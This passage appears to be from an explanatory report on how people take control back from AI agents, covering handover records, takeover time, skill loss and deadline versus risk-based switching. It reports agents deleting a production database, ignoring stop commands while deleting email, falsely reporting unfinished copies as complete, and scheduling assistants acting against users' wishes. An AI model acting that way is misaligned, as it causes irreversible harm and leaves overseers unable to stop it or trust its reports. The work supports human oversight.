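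Fixed rules may also work better than the agent's own judgment for winding down unfinished work. In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave 29 interrupted tasks to each of two models running on local hardware. Given only the evidence, the models safely completed 9 of 58 attempts, and the safety check rejected 317 of their 399 proposals as unsafe. When a planning program recommended each next step, they completed 30. Stronger models might need less help, but the safety check would still be useful.

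Wind-down grants remain untested. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found only 27 that offer any kind of rollback. They found none that measures the reversal of an agent's outside effects after its authority has lapsed.

### Interruption and repair in existing products

People today usually end an agent's authority with a pause or stop button. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, studied 22 agent systems and identified six interface features that regulators could require. One lets users interrupt the agent or take over its task, as users of OpenAI's Operator could. Others include editable memory and a visible record of the agent's plans and actions.

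The researchers point out that an interruption control is only as good as its handling of actions already under way. They don't choose between having the agent abort immediately, finish the current step or roll back. They recommend first regulating the features that companies have least reason to build without a requirement. By that test, the handling of half-finished actions may need a rule more than the stop button does, because customers can see the button before they buy. The researchers also want evaluators to check that required features behave as expected, which here would mean pressing the button in the middle of an action.

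Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, examined what happens when such controls fail. They started with 3,754 records from two public databases of AI incidents, selected 950 candidates and kept 695 in which a deployed agent had failed in its dealings with people. They used these to define 12 types of failure, and an incident could belong to more than one. Two researchers independently coded 139 incidents to test the categories and agreed well. They also coded an agent's autonomy as low if a person took part in each of its contributions, and high if the agent took the lead.

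Three of the types concern interruption and repair:

| Failure | Incidents | High autonomy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time to intervene | 60 | 54 | A coding agent deleted the company PocketOS's production database and backups in about nine seconds |
| A stop or handover that didn't work | 42 | 17 | An agent went on deleting a user's email despite repeated stop commands |
| No effective repair | 42 | 20 | An agent removed a stranger from a waitlist and couldn't restore the place |

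These counts cover only publicly reported failures, so they don't measure how often agents fail. The collection also extends beyond agents in the usual sense, since 453 of the 695 incidents involved low autonomy and many of those concerned chatbots or voice assistants. The databases don't record how many actions an agent took after the last human input or whether anyone could undo the result, so readers can't tell from them how many incidents a time limit would have prevented.

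A short-lived token would not have saved the PocketOS database, because the deletion took nine seconds and even a one-minute token lasts longer than that. The agent used a token that was issued for managing web domains but also allowed it to delete production data, so narrower permissions would have helped more than an earlier expiry.

In the email case, the user used her phone to tell the agent to stop, but it carried on. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 messages. Revoking its access at the mail service might have worked sooner, because the service could have refused the deletions whatever the agent did.

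Wang and colleagues conclude that users need controls between full delegation and shutdown. A wind-down grant would be one such control, but it couldn't have restored the stranger's place on the waitlist. The researchers argue that an action can be undone only if it preserves what is needed to reverse it, so operators have to decide before the task starts which irreversible actions to permit.

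## What does a person need in order to take control back?

The invoice agent lost its access at midnight on 31 December, with 60 journal entries posted, the 61st in doubt and 39 not started. On Monday 4 January, an accountant has to finish the job. An expired token was enough to stop the agent, but to take over, the accountant needs time to act before the delay does harm, knowledge of the state of the work, and the skill to do it. They also need standing, which means access to the accounts and the company's permission to make decisions about them.

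Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that escalating a problem to a person is ineffective if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to deal with it. Companies often assume that the person they hand a problem to will cope.

Engineers met this difficulty long before AI agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, looked mainly at process industries, such as chemical plants, where machines did the routine work and operators stepped in when something went wrong. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave operators the rest, which are mostly abnormal cases. Operators seldom see these cases, so they get little practice and are less skilled than an ordinary operator, even though taking over a plant that is already malfunctioning requires more skill.

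The invoice agent could divide the work in the same way. Suppose that each quarter it settles the 95 invoices that match their purchase orders and leaves the five disputed ones to the accountant. The accountant then sees none of the routine invoices that would show them what a normal one looks like. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people, because people intervene so rarely.

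### Time to take over

Automated driving has produced the most detailed measurements of takeovers. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time ran from the car's request, or from the start of a hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies' 520 average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

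Drivers took 1.33 seconds longer to take over when they were holding a phone or another device. They were a second faster on their second takeover in an experiment than on their first. They also took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time, so a fast takeover partly reflects urgency as well as ability. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, drivers took nearly 20 seconds on average.

A designer who allowed 2.72 seconds would therefore be making a serious mistake. In *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020), two of the researchers point out that individual drivers could take much longer than the averages, and that collisions come from these outliers. They add that the analysis measured how long people took, not how well they drove afterward, so a driver who grabbed the wheel in two seconds and swerved into the next lane would count as fast. Almost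 all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car.

UN Regulation 157, which sets requirements for automated lane-keeping systems, provides for drivers who don't respond at all. The car issues a transition demand, a warning that the driver must resume control, and keeps driving while it waits. If the driver doesn't take over, the car begins a minimum-risk maneuver: it turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting this maneuver, unless it has a severe fault. Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time in the meta-analysis.

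The regulation also covers handovers that the car can foresee, such as at the end of a motorway. The car must demand that the driver take over early enough that it could still stop before that point if the driver never answered. An agent's end date is just as foreseeable. If the invoice agent has to stop posting at 23:45 to wind down by midnight, it should send its request to the accountant earlier, during working hours. If nobody accepts, the agent should still wind down on schedule.

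Reaction times leave out much of what a handover is like for the driver. For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 US drivers of partly automated cars, 12 of them in Teslas. One driver found handovers predictable because the car only disengaged when it lacked the input it needed. Others found them frightening. One said the car gave back control at a right-angle bend on a country road because it couldn't see around the corner. A driver relying on the automation might not have been watching for that bend.

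Some drivers took control by accident when they touched the brake out of habit or gripped the wheel too firmly. Sixteen volunteers are too few to show how common any of this is, but the accidents suggest that software should require a deliberate act before a person takes control. Regulation 157 requires a threshold on steering input so that a slight touch doesn't override the system. A company could similarly require the accountant to accept the reconciliation explicitly. Opening a notification, or belonging to the team whose shared inbox received it, shouldn't count as acceptance.

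A software agent can usually give people far more than ten seconds to take over. The 39 remaining invoices can wait over a weekend, though the delay may cost a late fee if a supplier is due a payment. But a driver who looks up can see most of what matters through the windshield, while the accountant has to reconstruct eleven weeks of work from a ledger, a queue, emails and the agent's own notes.

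Some agent failures happen too fast for people to intervene, as when the coding agent deleted PocketOS's database in about nine seconds. Bainbridge argues that a system should shut down automatically if doing so is simple and cheap. If a process can run unattended for several minutes, a person may be able to work out what is happening and shut it down manually. A failure that unfolds within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If designers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process. For the coding agent, that would have meant withholding permission to delete production data.

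### Knowing where the work stands

Plant operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. According to Bainbridge, they used this time to work out predictions and decisions they would need later, rather than to memorize readings. An operator who is called in suddenly hasn't had time to do this and must act on minimal information.

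*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) tested the effect by having people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions from stored rules. The researchers varied how much control people kept, from doing the task by hand to full automation, and then made the expert system fail. After the failure, people with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to make decisions. People who had kept more control lost less of their grasp of the situation. The researchers thought this loss probably happened because people went from actively working on the task to passively watching it. People under automation could still report the basic data, but they understood less of what it meant for the task.

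In a later experiment, reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had 30 people control a simulation in which the work was divided between person and computer in different ways and the automation failed several times. While the automation worked, people benefited most from having the computer carry out the chosen actions. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

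This is discouraging for agents, because people delegate actions to them. The experiments may even understate the problem. Their participants were at the controls when the automation failed, whereas the accountant was at home for the holiday and may never have seen the agent at work. The accountant has to learn what happened from a record.

In *Agentic Metacognition*, Xu (2025) proposes such a record for low-code agents, which people assemble from ready-made parts with little or no programming. A second, smaller program monitors the agent and starts a handover if, for example, the agent repeats the same call three times, takes unusually long or reaches a decision that needs human judgment. This monitor gives the person the conversation log, the original request, any partial results and the state of the task. It also writes a summary of what the agent was trying to do and why the agent stopped.

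The invoice agent needs a record with more in it:

| Part of the record | What the accountant would find | Xu's protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | Reconcile third-quarter invoices and post adjustments under $500; who approved it, and when it ended | Included |
| Work done and pending | 60 entries with their ledger numbers; the 61st sent without a reply; 39 invoices not started | Partial results and the state of the task |
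| Open commitments | The agent promised a supplier an answer about a disputed charge by 5 January | No separate item |
| Failed attempts | Two searches for a missing receipt, and where the agent looked | In the log, and in the summary if they caused the handover |
| Doubts | Two invoices may be duplicates, but the agent treated them as separate | No separate item |
| Remaining access | The mission has expired and no tokens are valid; which employees can post entries | Not included |

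Open commitments are the easiest item to lose. The promise to the supplier doesn't appear in the ledger, and in a long conversation log it might be one sentence among thousands. The supplier still expects an answer on 5 January, the day after the accountant starts. Mirsky and colleagues recommend that software that coordinates agents track responsibilities and outstanding commitments alongside the state of the work.

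The record should also include the 61st entry's duplicate-detection key and the key's expiry time, so the accountant knows whether resending the entry is safe.

The agent shouldn't write the whole record itself. In the file-copying tests described earlier, agents reported 21 of 23 missed copies as complete, and an accountant who relied on a similar claim might leave invoices unpaid. Software can copy the posted entries from the ledger and the agent's remaining permissions from the authorization server. Only the agent can supply its doubts and most of its failed attempts, so the accountant should check those parts before relying on them. The agent has to update the record after each entry, because it might crash before the deadline and can't read the ledger once the deadline passes.

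A good record saves time mainly by showing the accountant where to look. Checking all 60 posted entries at three minutes each would take three hours. If the list comes straight from the ledger, the accountant can start with the 61st entry, the possible duplicates and the supplier's deadline, then check only a sample of the 60. Those three items should be at the top of the record, with the full log linked below.

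Even a good record doesn't guarantee understanding. Industrial plants often made operators keep a written log to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An accountant can likewise read a handover record without taking it in. Before the accountant accepts the job, the company could ask them to identify the unsettled entry and say how they will resolve it.

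Xu tested a prototype by running an agent 512 times without the monitor and 517 times with it. The success rate rose from 75.78% to 83.56%, which Xu presents as evidence for the design. But the monitored agent handed over only three tasks, and Xu counted one of those as a success. If that task had failed, the success rate would still have been 83.37%, so almost all of the improvement must have some other cause.

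The test can't show whether the handover record helps anyone either. All 517 monitored runs together took less than a tenth of a second, so nobody could have read a summary or finished a task during them. The test also covered only one predefined type of failure. Xu leaves studies with real users to future work, so the contents of both records are based on reasoning about what people need.

### Skills that fade and skills that never form

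In the plants Bainbridge describes, an experienced operator changes a setting with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has only been monitoring may perform like a beginner. They may also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a plant fault or their own clumsy correction.

Mental skills fade too, because people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She used the case to show how much skill matters to workers, who want to know they could take over if they had to.

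The most direct recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at several centers who perform colonoscopies, bowel examinations in which they look for growths called adenomas that can become cancerous. After several months of routinely using AI to help find adenomas, the doctors detected them significantly less often in examinations without AI. This resembles taking control back from an AI agent, because the doctors had to work without the help they were used to. But the study was observational, so other changes over those months, such as a different mix of patients, might explain part of the decline.

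People can also fail to learn a skill in the first place. In a randomized trial that Anthropic published in 2026, software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those who had the assistant did worse on a quiz afterward, especially on questions about finding errors in code. Among them, developers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who had it write the code for them. The quiz came soon after a short task, so the trial is better evidence about learning than about skills that people have practiced for years.

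In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) connect the colonoscopy result to other studies. In one, people who had relied more on GPS over their lives had poorer spatial memory when they had to navigate unaided. In another, people who wrote essays with a language model remembered less of what they had written. Margondai and colleagues concede that several of these findings are correlational or come from preprints, and they call the pattern "convergent rather than conclusive".

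People relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it. Margondai and colleagues accept this but argue that fading skills are still a problem, because relearning takes time and the person performs badly during exactly the period when others depend on them. How serious this is depends on the task. An accountant can spend a morning remembering how to reconcile invoices and have a colleague check the first few, but a pilot whose automation has just disconnected has to fly the plane immediately.

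None of these studies followed people who took over a half-finished task from an agent. They make it plausible that an accountant who hasn't reconciled an invoice for two years would struggle, but they don't show how much.

### Standing to act

An administrator can revoke the invoice mission but may know nothing about accounting. The accountant may know how to correct the ledger but have no right to revoke the mission. The accountant may also have no right to post entries, if the company withdrew it when the agent took over the work. Neither can recover alone from a bad run, and neither can use the agent's permissions, because those belonged to the mission and ended with it.

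The company can prevent this by naming in advance who may stop the agent and who may finish its work, with a deputy for each, and by checking that their accounts still work. But a permanent emergency account with broad permissions would recreate the problem that time limits are meant to solve. An account that stays locked until a handover begins, and locks again when the accountant finishes, would be safer.

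Formal permission to halt an agent may not be enough. A junior employee who has it may still hesitate if halting the agent would delay the quarterly accounts and nobody has said that a delay is acceptable. One proposal for chemical plants would list the conditions for switching off AI, such as faulty sensor data or unstable adjustments, and let the operator at the console act on them without waiting for a distant AI team. A supervisor would then decide how long the AI stays off. Security staff would investigate but couldn't veto an urgent safety decision.

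*The oversight paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum opinion article, notes that European data-protection regulators require more than a token human review of an automated decision. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and enough knowledge to weigh the relevant data.

The person who takes over may also be blamed if something goes wrong. A driver Perry and Ammari interviewed had read about cars that disengaged just before an accident, and the researchers ask who is accountable when control comes back at such a moment. Margondai and colleagues propose that responsibility should pass to a person only once they have shown they can take control. Until then, the person would continue to share it with the system's developers and the organizations that deployed and authorized it.

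The proposal would give companies a reason to write good handover records. If the accountant resent the 61st entry and posted it twice because the record omitted the key's expiry, the company couldn't treat the error as the accountant's alone. This is an ethical argument, though, and a court or an employer might assign responsibility differently.

### Staffing and drills

A company that plans for one handover at a time will underestimate the staff it needs, because agents can stop together. If the authorization server fails, all the agents that depend on it lose their access within one token lifetime. Suppose this happens to the company with 40 agents, and each agent's task takes 15 to 30 minutes to understand, the time incoming operators needed to understand a plant. Reading the handover records would then take 10 to 20 hours of staff time, not counting the work itself.

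One person on call can't handle all the agents' tasks at once, but most of the tasks can wait. The company could rank them in advance by how soon a delay would do harm, so that an agent in the middle of restoring a payment system gets attention within minutes and invoices wait until Monday. The company needs enough qualified people to handle the urgent tasks, including at night.

Those people also need practice. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that isn't feasible. A simple simulator can teach the basic behavior of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training has to cover general strategies as well as known problems. She also finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and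 then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

The World Economic Forum article similarly recommends that organizations require knowledge workers to do structured practice without AI, rather than leave it to individual good intentions. It compares these workers with pilots, who must regularly fly without the autopilot. It also recommends that oversight rules require people to demonstrate that they can override the system.

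The proposal for chemical plants is stricter. It asks organizations to prove they could operate for 72 hours without AI, within agreed limits on errors. They would measure how long people take to reach safe manual control, how many errors they make, and what share of the staff has taken part in a drill. After an AI failure, the AI would return first as an adviser while people kept running the plant. The proposal rests on an analogy with aviation and an imagined exercise, so it has no results showing whether such drills work or what they cost.

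Seventy-two hours is arbitrary for most agents. A company should set the period based on how long repairing or replacing the agent would take and how long the work can wait. Invoice reconciliation, for example, could stop for a week without much harm, so a drill would test whether people can resume the work rather than keep it going without a break.

Such a drill could be small. Once a quarter, the company suspends the agent partway through a batch and gives an accountant the handover record and ten unfinished invoices. The accountant settles them without the agent's help, using their own login. The company records how long they take to work out what the agent has done, how many entries they get wrong, and whether they lack any permission they need. It could also plant an error in the record, such as an entry marked as pending that is already in the ledger, to see whether the accountant checks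 the record.

In the driving studies, people took back control a second faster on their second attempt, which is somewhat encouraging. But that improvement was in reaction time within a single experiment, so it can't be used to estimate how often an accountant would need to practice. The company would have to find that out by lengthening the interval between its own drills until performance starts to drop.

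### When the agent is better at the job

Drills and records only help a person who can do the work, and eventually the supervisor may not be able to. The World Economic Forum article cites GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts score about 65%. A version of GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out in late 2023, and by 2026 the leading model scored about 94%. The article acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, and answering exam questions isn't the same as taking over a task. But if an agent reasons better than its supervisor about most of a job, practice may never bring the supervisor up to the agent's level.

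Bainbridge described a version of this problem in 1983, calling the human monitor's job "an impossible task". If a company installs a computer because human judgment is inadequate, it can't sensibly ask a person to judge whether the computer is right. A person also can't follow the computer's calculations in real time.

One answer is that a person can take control back without being able to do the work as well as the agent. The accountant has to put the accounts in a safe state, where the work can be left without further harm, and then decide who finishes it. They can do this even if they reconcile invoices more slowly and less accurately than the agent did. Bainbridge herself acknowledged that people could judge a computer's decisions at a higher level, by asking whether they are acceptable. An accountant can see that a supplier shouldn't receive the same payment twice without being able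 to reproduce the agent's matching method. This answer is convincing for work that can stop safely and has results that people can check, which includes most bookkeeping.

A company could also slow the agent down. Bainbridge argued that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a pace they can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. Companies will be reluctant to accept that loss of efficiency for every task, but it is easier to justify for the few steps that people would find hardest to repair.

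*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge's paper, disputes the view that people are the weaker component. It argues that human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, tends to treat variation in human performance as a liability to eliminate or control, even though few of the field's common solutions would work without that variation. People notice when a situation doesn't fit the procedure, and they improvise. This supports keeping people involved in unusual cases, such as a supplier that has changed its name and bank account in the same week. But improvisation depends on familiarity with the work, so people still need to maintain that familiarity.

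None of these answers covers work that no available person can do, that can't be stopped safely, and whose results nobody can check in time. A person could have legal authority over such a task, valid credentials and a full handover record, and still be unable to do anything useful. A second agent might take over, but then control would pass to another machine instead of returning to a person. Bainbridge's rule for very fast failures seems right here too. If failure would be unacceptable and there is no reliable automatic fallback, the company shouldn't delegate the task.

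## Should control return on a schedule or when risk rises?

The invoice agent's authority ends and control returns to people on 31 December, a date somebody chose in October. If the agent starts posting entries to the wrong accounts on 3 November, the end date won't stop it for another eight weeks. A company could instead have a person take over when the agent shows signs of going wrong. The company would then need a rule for when to interrupt the agent, how long to wait for a person to respond, and when to give the work back.

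### Ask, wait, then what?

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes a transfer-of-control strategy, which sets out in advance who may make a decision, for how long, and who gets it next. For example, H(5)A means that the agent asks a human and decides for itself if no reply comes within five minutes. A strategy can also include a step, written D, that allows more time for the decision. An agent that manages a meeting might postpone it by 15 minutes, which inconveniences the other attendees but gives its user longer to reply.

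The best waiting time depends on how quickly the person tends to answer, how much better their decision would be, and how fast the cost of delay grows. Suppose the person is equally likely to answer in any minute, takes *m* minutes on average, and makes a decision worth *q* more than the agent's. Another minute of waiting then has a chance of about 1/*m* of producing an answer. Maximizing the expected value in the model gives a simple rule for this case: the agent should stop waiting when

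cost of another minute = *q* / *m*

Say the invoice agent asks an accountant about a disputed invoice, and the accountant's decision is worth $60 more than its own. Delay costs almost nothing at first, but the cost per minute rises by 10 cents every minute. If the accountant is out and takes an hour to answer on average, another minute of waiting is worth $1, so the agent should give up after ten minutes. If the accountant is at a desk and takes five minutes on average, another minute of waiting is worth $12, so the agent should be prepared to wait two hours.

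Waiting longer for the faster person makes sense because waiting for the slower one rarely helps. The accountant at the desk will almost certainly answer long before the two hours are up, while the absent accountant has only a 15% chance of answering within ten minutes.

If the cost of delay stays at 50 cents a minute, the agent should wait for the absent accountant indefinitely, because each further minute of waiting is worth as much as the last. Scerri and colleagues conclude more generally that when the cost of delay and the chance of an answer are both steady, an agent that was right to ask has no reason to take the decision back.

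### What went wrong with Friday

The researchers tested these ideas in their own group at the University of Southern California. From June to December 2000, ten people there used software assistants, each called Friday, to reschedule meetings, order lunch and find speakers. An early version learned from its user's past choices when to ask and when to act on its own. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room with no word from the absent user.

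The designers gave users five minutes to answer, after which Friday acted on its own. But users took about five minutes on average to answer at a workstation, an hour on a handheld device, and two days to decide whether to give a talk. If people are equally likely to answer at any moment, 63% of answers from a workstation would arrive within five minutes, but only 8% of those from a handheld would.

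One Friday canceled the group's weekly research meeting when the limit ran out. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. The same assistant canceled a meeting with the division director because it had generalized too broadly from earlier examples. A Friday also postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, for a total of about four hours. Each postponement followed a rule it had learned, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

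A waiting limit is safe only if the step that follows it is safe. In the first two cases, when the limit expired, the decision passed to software that couldn't make it well.

The replacement version planned several steps ahead and weighed the harm of a wrong decision against the drawbacks of waiting, postponing the meeting and interrupting the user. It could postpone a meeting at most three times, and users could forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime. Scerri and colleagues report that none of the four kinds of failure recurred, though Friday sometimes asked its user a few minutes earlier than necessary. Some users also began arriving early, in case their assistant decided they were late and delayed the meeting. This before-and-after comparison covers one small group that included the system's designers, so it shows that the approach was usable but doesn't establish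 how much safer it was.

A fixed rule did work well enough for one of Friday's jobs. When the group chose speakers by auction, the bids and the harm from delay followed much the same pattern each time. The researchers replaced the planning software with three lines of code that waited for the team leader and then closed the auction. On records of three past auctions, the two versions closed the bidding within hours of each other, though auctions could stay open for days. Routine work with steady risks may therefore gain little from a more complex rule.

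Most of Friday's strategies ended with the agent making the decision. An agent can't do that once its authority has expired, and shouldn't if someone has suspended it for making errors. The invoice agent should instead ask the accountant, then a deputy, and then wind down. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that transfer-of-control strategies could govern when today's agents act, ask for authorization or return control. They add that the models would have to account for uncertain tool results, irreversible actions, permissions and the availability of people.

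### When one error makes another more likely

Friday's planner responded to where its user was and how late the meeting was running, but it didn't treat its own recent mistakes as a warning. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which recent mistakes serve as that warning. An agent's error stays in the material it works from, so the agent may base its next step on a wrong claim.

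In their example, a coding agent tried to read a script at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Later in the session, it reported that a setup step was missing from a file, but the step was there. The researchers call the failed read an "action incident" and the false report a "state incident."

In its simplest form, with one kind of error, the model is

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ φ(*t* − *t*ₖ)

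Here λ(*t*) is the expected number of errors per hour at time *t*, and μ is the base rate when nothing has gone wrong recently. Each past error, at time *t*ₖ, adds an amount φ that shrinks over time. Statisticians call this a Hawkes process. The full version tracks both kinds of incident and lets each raise the rate of the other. It also assumes that closer checking by a person weakens the effect.

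Suppose the base rate is 0.1 errors an hour, each error adds 0.4, and that added risk halves every hour. The rate jumps to 0.5 right after an error, then falls to 0.3 after one hour and 0.2 after two. If a second error occurs one hour after the first, the rate jumps from 0.3 to 0.7.

Yan and colleagues checked whether error history helps to predict later errors in two collections of agent records. The first held 163 coding sessions from five software projects. The researchers reserved 78 of these, containing 52 incidents, to test the fitted models. The second held 950 benchmark runs with 9,017 decisions, of which 270 were failures. In each case, they compared a model that used error history with one that had the same information about context but no history. The scores are in nats, units of log likelihood, and a positive gain means better predictions:

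| Prediction | Gain from error history | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| When errors occur in coding sessions | 10.0 nats | 3.0 to 17.6 |
| When they occur and of which kind | 15.3 nats | 6.1 to 25.2 |
| Whether a benchmark decision fails | 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions | 1.9 to 7.0 |

All three intervals exclude zero, but the benchmark gain is modest. About 30 in every 1,000 decisions failed, so a gain of 4.2 nats is about the same as giving each failure a 15% higher probability than the model without history did.

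The researchers call these analyses exploratory. Their error labels are provisional, and they chose the larger test set after trying other versions of the model. The intervals don't account for that choice. Better prediction also doesn't prove that one error causes the next. A confusing project could produce several errors close together even if none affected the others. In that case, recent errors would still be a useful warning, but correcting them might not prevent more.

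### A takeover policy tested in simulation

The records show only that history helps prediction. To study takeovers, Yan and colleagues simulated a project in which either a person or an AI system is in control. A learning program decided how closely the person should check the work and how urgently to switch control. It set a rate of switching rather than an exact time, and the average wait for a switch was one divided by that rate. Even at the highest rate allowed, the wait averaged a quarter of a time unit in a project lasting eight. The researchers say this method is no substitute for an emergency stop.

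The score adds up the project's benefits and subtracts the costs of operation, checking, risk and switching. All the scores were negative, so a score closer to zero is better:

| Policy | AI in control at the start | Person in control at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Never switch | −98.1 | −96.0 |
| Switch without a timed record of errors | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Switch using a timed record of errors | −93.6 | −94.7 |

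The policy with a timed record did best from both starting points. Without the record, the program still had a running count of errors, but when a person started in control, its switching was worse than never switching. The same record didn't help when the program was trained with two other common methods.

The share of time the person was in control depended heavily on how strongly each error was assumed to affect later ones. When the AI system started in control, the person was in control for 0.9% of the time if this effect was half its normal strength, 46.4% at normal strength, and 73.6% at one and a half times normal strength. A company that misjudged this effect for its own agent could therefore adopt a very different policy from the one it needed.

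Higher switching fees kept control with whoever had it first, so the choice of who starts matters more when fees are high. As the fee for each switch rose from half the normal level to double, the person's share of time in control fell slightly in projects that started with the AI system, from 45.4% to 43.0%. In projects that started with the person, it rose from 58.1% to 82.5%.

No real agent or supervisor has used this policy. In their simulation, Yan and colleagues decided how errors spread, and assumed that checking reduces the spread and that the supervisor learns of each error promptly. They acknowledge that late detection would let errors accumulate before a takeover and might make continuous supervision more valuable, but they leave this to future work.

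### The cost of changing hands

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) makes these costs explicit in a switching rule. The rule compares the expected future cost of leaving a robot in control with that of having a person control it. The difference, *D*, is the amount the team saves if the person has control. The cost to the person of taking over, such as attention, is *h*, and the cost to the robot's side of requesting a handover is *a*. Because the person may fail to step in, the rule also includes *p*, the probability that an override happens when it should.

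While the robot is in control, there are two thresholds:

- Below *h*/*p*, the robot should keep control.
- Between *h*/*p* and *a*/(1 − *p*), the person should override without waiting for a request.
- Above *a*/(1 − *p*), the robot should request a handover, which makes the transfer certain.

In the paper's example, *h* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.2. With an attentive person, for whom *p* is 0.7, the thresholds are about 0.43 and 0.67. If *p* falls below *h*/(*h* + *a*), or 0.6, relying on the person to override is never the best choice. The robot then has to request the handover, which is worthwhile once *D* exceeds *h* + *a*, or 0.5.

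Returning control to the robot also carries a penalty of 0.5, so the person should return it only when the robot's advantage exceeds 0.5. Between the thresholds for switching in each direction, whoever has control should keep it. Without this gap, small changes in the estimates could switch control back and forth.

Overseers of AI agents may have a very low *p*. In Anthropic's experiment on approval prompts, testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. Refusing a command differs from taking over a task, but at that rate *D* would have to be more than seven times the cost of taking over before it was worth relying on people to step in unprompted. A company would do better to have its software request the handover.

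Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule on a simulated drone descending to a set height, with a second control program in place of the person. Over 1,000 runs, the rule had an average score of 40.5 (lower is better), compared with 43.2 when the simulated person always had control and 45.6 when the robot did. These are reductions of 6% and 11%. In their conclusion, they report 35% and 47%, which their results don't support. They also supplied the correct value of *p* at each step, which a real system would have to estimate from how often people had intervened before.

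The worst result, 55.3, came from a simple rule that gave the person control whenever the drone was too far from its target. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute this to unnecessary switches, but the rule switched less than once per run on average, while their own method switched 1.8 times. The timing of the switches probably did more harm than their number. A company that plans to trigger takeovers from an error alarm could therefore choose a plausible threshold and still do worse than with no switching at all.

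### What a deadline does better

A fixed deadline needs none of these estimates. The accounting system can refuse an expired token even if nobody has noticed an error, the monitoring software has crashed, or the agent has reported false successes all day. A risk-based rule works only if someone or something detects the errors, and the agents in the file-copying tests reported most of their missed copies as complete. Error history also cannot predict the first error. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database took only about nine seconds, so a rule that waits for errors to accumulate would not have helped.

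The weakness of a deadline is that it stays the same whatever happens during the term. Shorter terms would stop a failing agent sooner but interrupt a reliable one more often.

A company can use both a schedule and a risk estimate, as long as the risk estimate can end the agent's authority early but never extend it. If a clean record could postpone the deadline, an agent whose errors went unnoticed would get more time.

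### One working day under both rules

Suppose the invoice agent may post entries from 09:00 to 17:00, and its errors follow the earlier example, with a base rate of 0.1 an hour. The company suspends posting when the estimated error rate reaches 0.6 and considers restoring it when the rate falls to 0.2. These thresholds are illustrative.

| Time | Event | Estimated errors an hour | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
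| 09:00 | The agent starts work | 0.1 | None |
| 10:00 | The accounting system rejects an entry to a closed account | 0.5 | The accountant checks more of the entries |
| 11:00 | The agent reports an invoice missing, but it is in the folder | 0.7 | The software suspends posting and alerts the accountant |
| 11:15 | The accountant hasn't answered | 0.6 | The software alerts a deputy, who takes over |
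| 13:35 | Nobody has found another error | 0.2 | The deputy decides whether to restore posting |
| 17:00 | The deadline arrives | Not needed | Posting authority ends |

Once suspended, the agent can post for at most another five minutes, until its last token expires. If the deadline had been the only limit, it would have gone on posting for six hours after the second error.

With these numbers, the formula suspends posting after any two errors within two hours. A company could adopt that simple rule directly.

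The gap between 0.6 and 0.2 accounts for the time and effort of switching control. If the company restored posting as soon as the rate fell below 0.6, the agent would get its authority back at about 11:16, one minute after the deputy took over, before they could work out what went wrong.

The agent posted nothing while it was suspended, so the estimate fell mainly because time passed. The low estimate at 13:35 therefore doesn't prove that the agent is fit to continue. The agent's notes may still list the invoice as missing. Before restoring access, the deputy should correct the notes and check that the reasons for the original approval still hold.

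If both errors had been wrong amounts that the accounting system accepted, nobody would have noticed them at the time. The estimate would have stayed at 0.1, and the agent would have kept posting. If the accountant found both errors at 14:00 and entered the times when they happened, the formula would give a rate of only 0.175, too low to suspend posting. The company could avoid this by counting each error from when it was found, which would raise the rate to 0.9 and suspend posting at once. If nobody found the errors that day, only the 17:00 deadline would stop the agent.

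## Will an agent accept the end of its authority?

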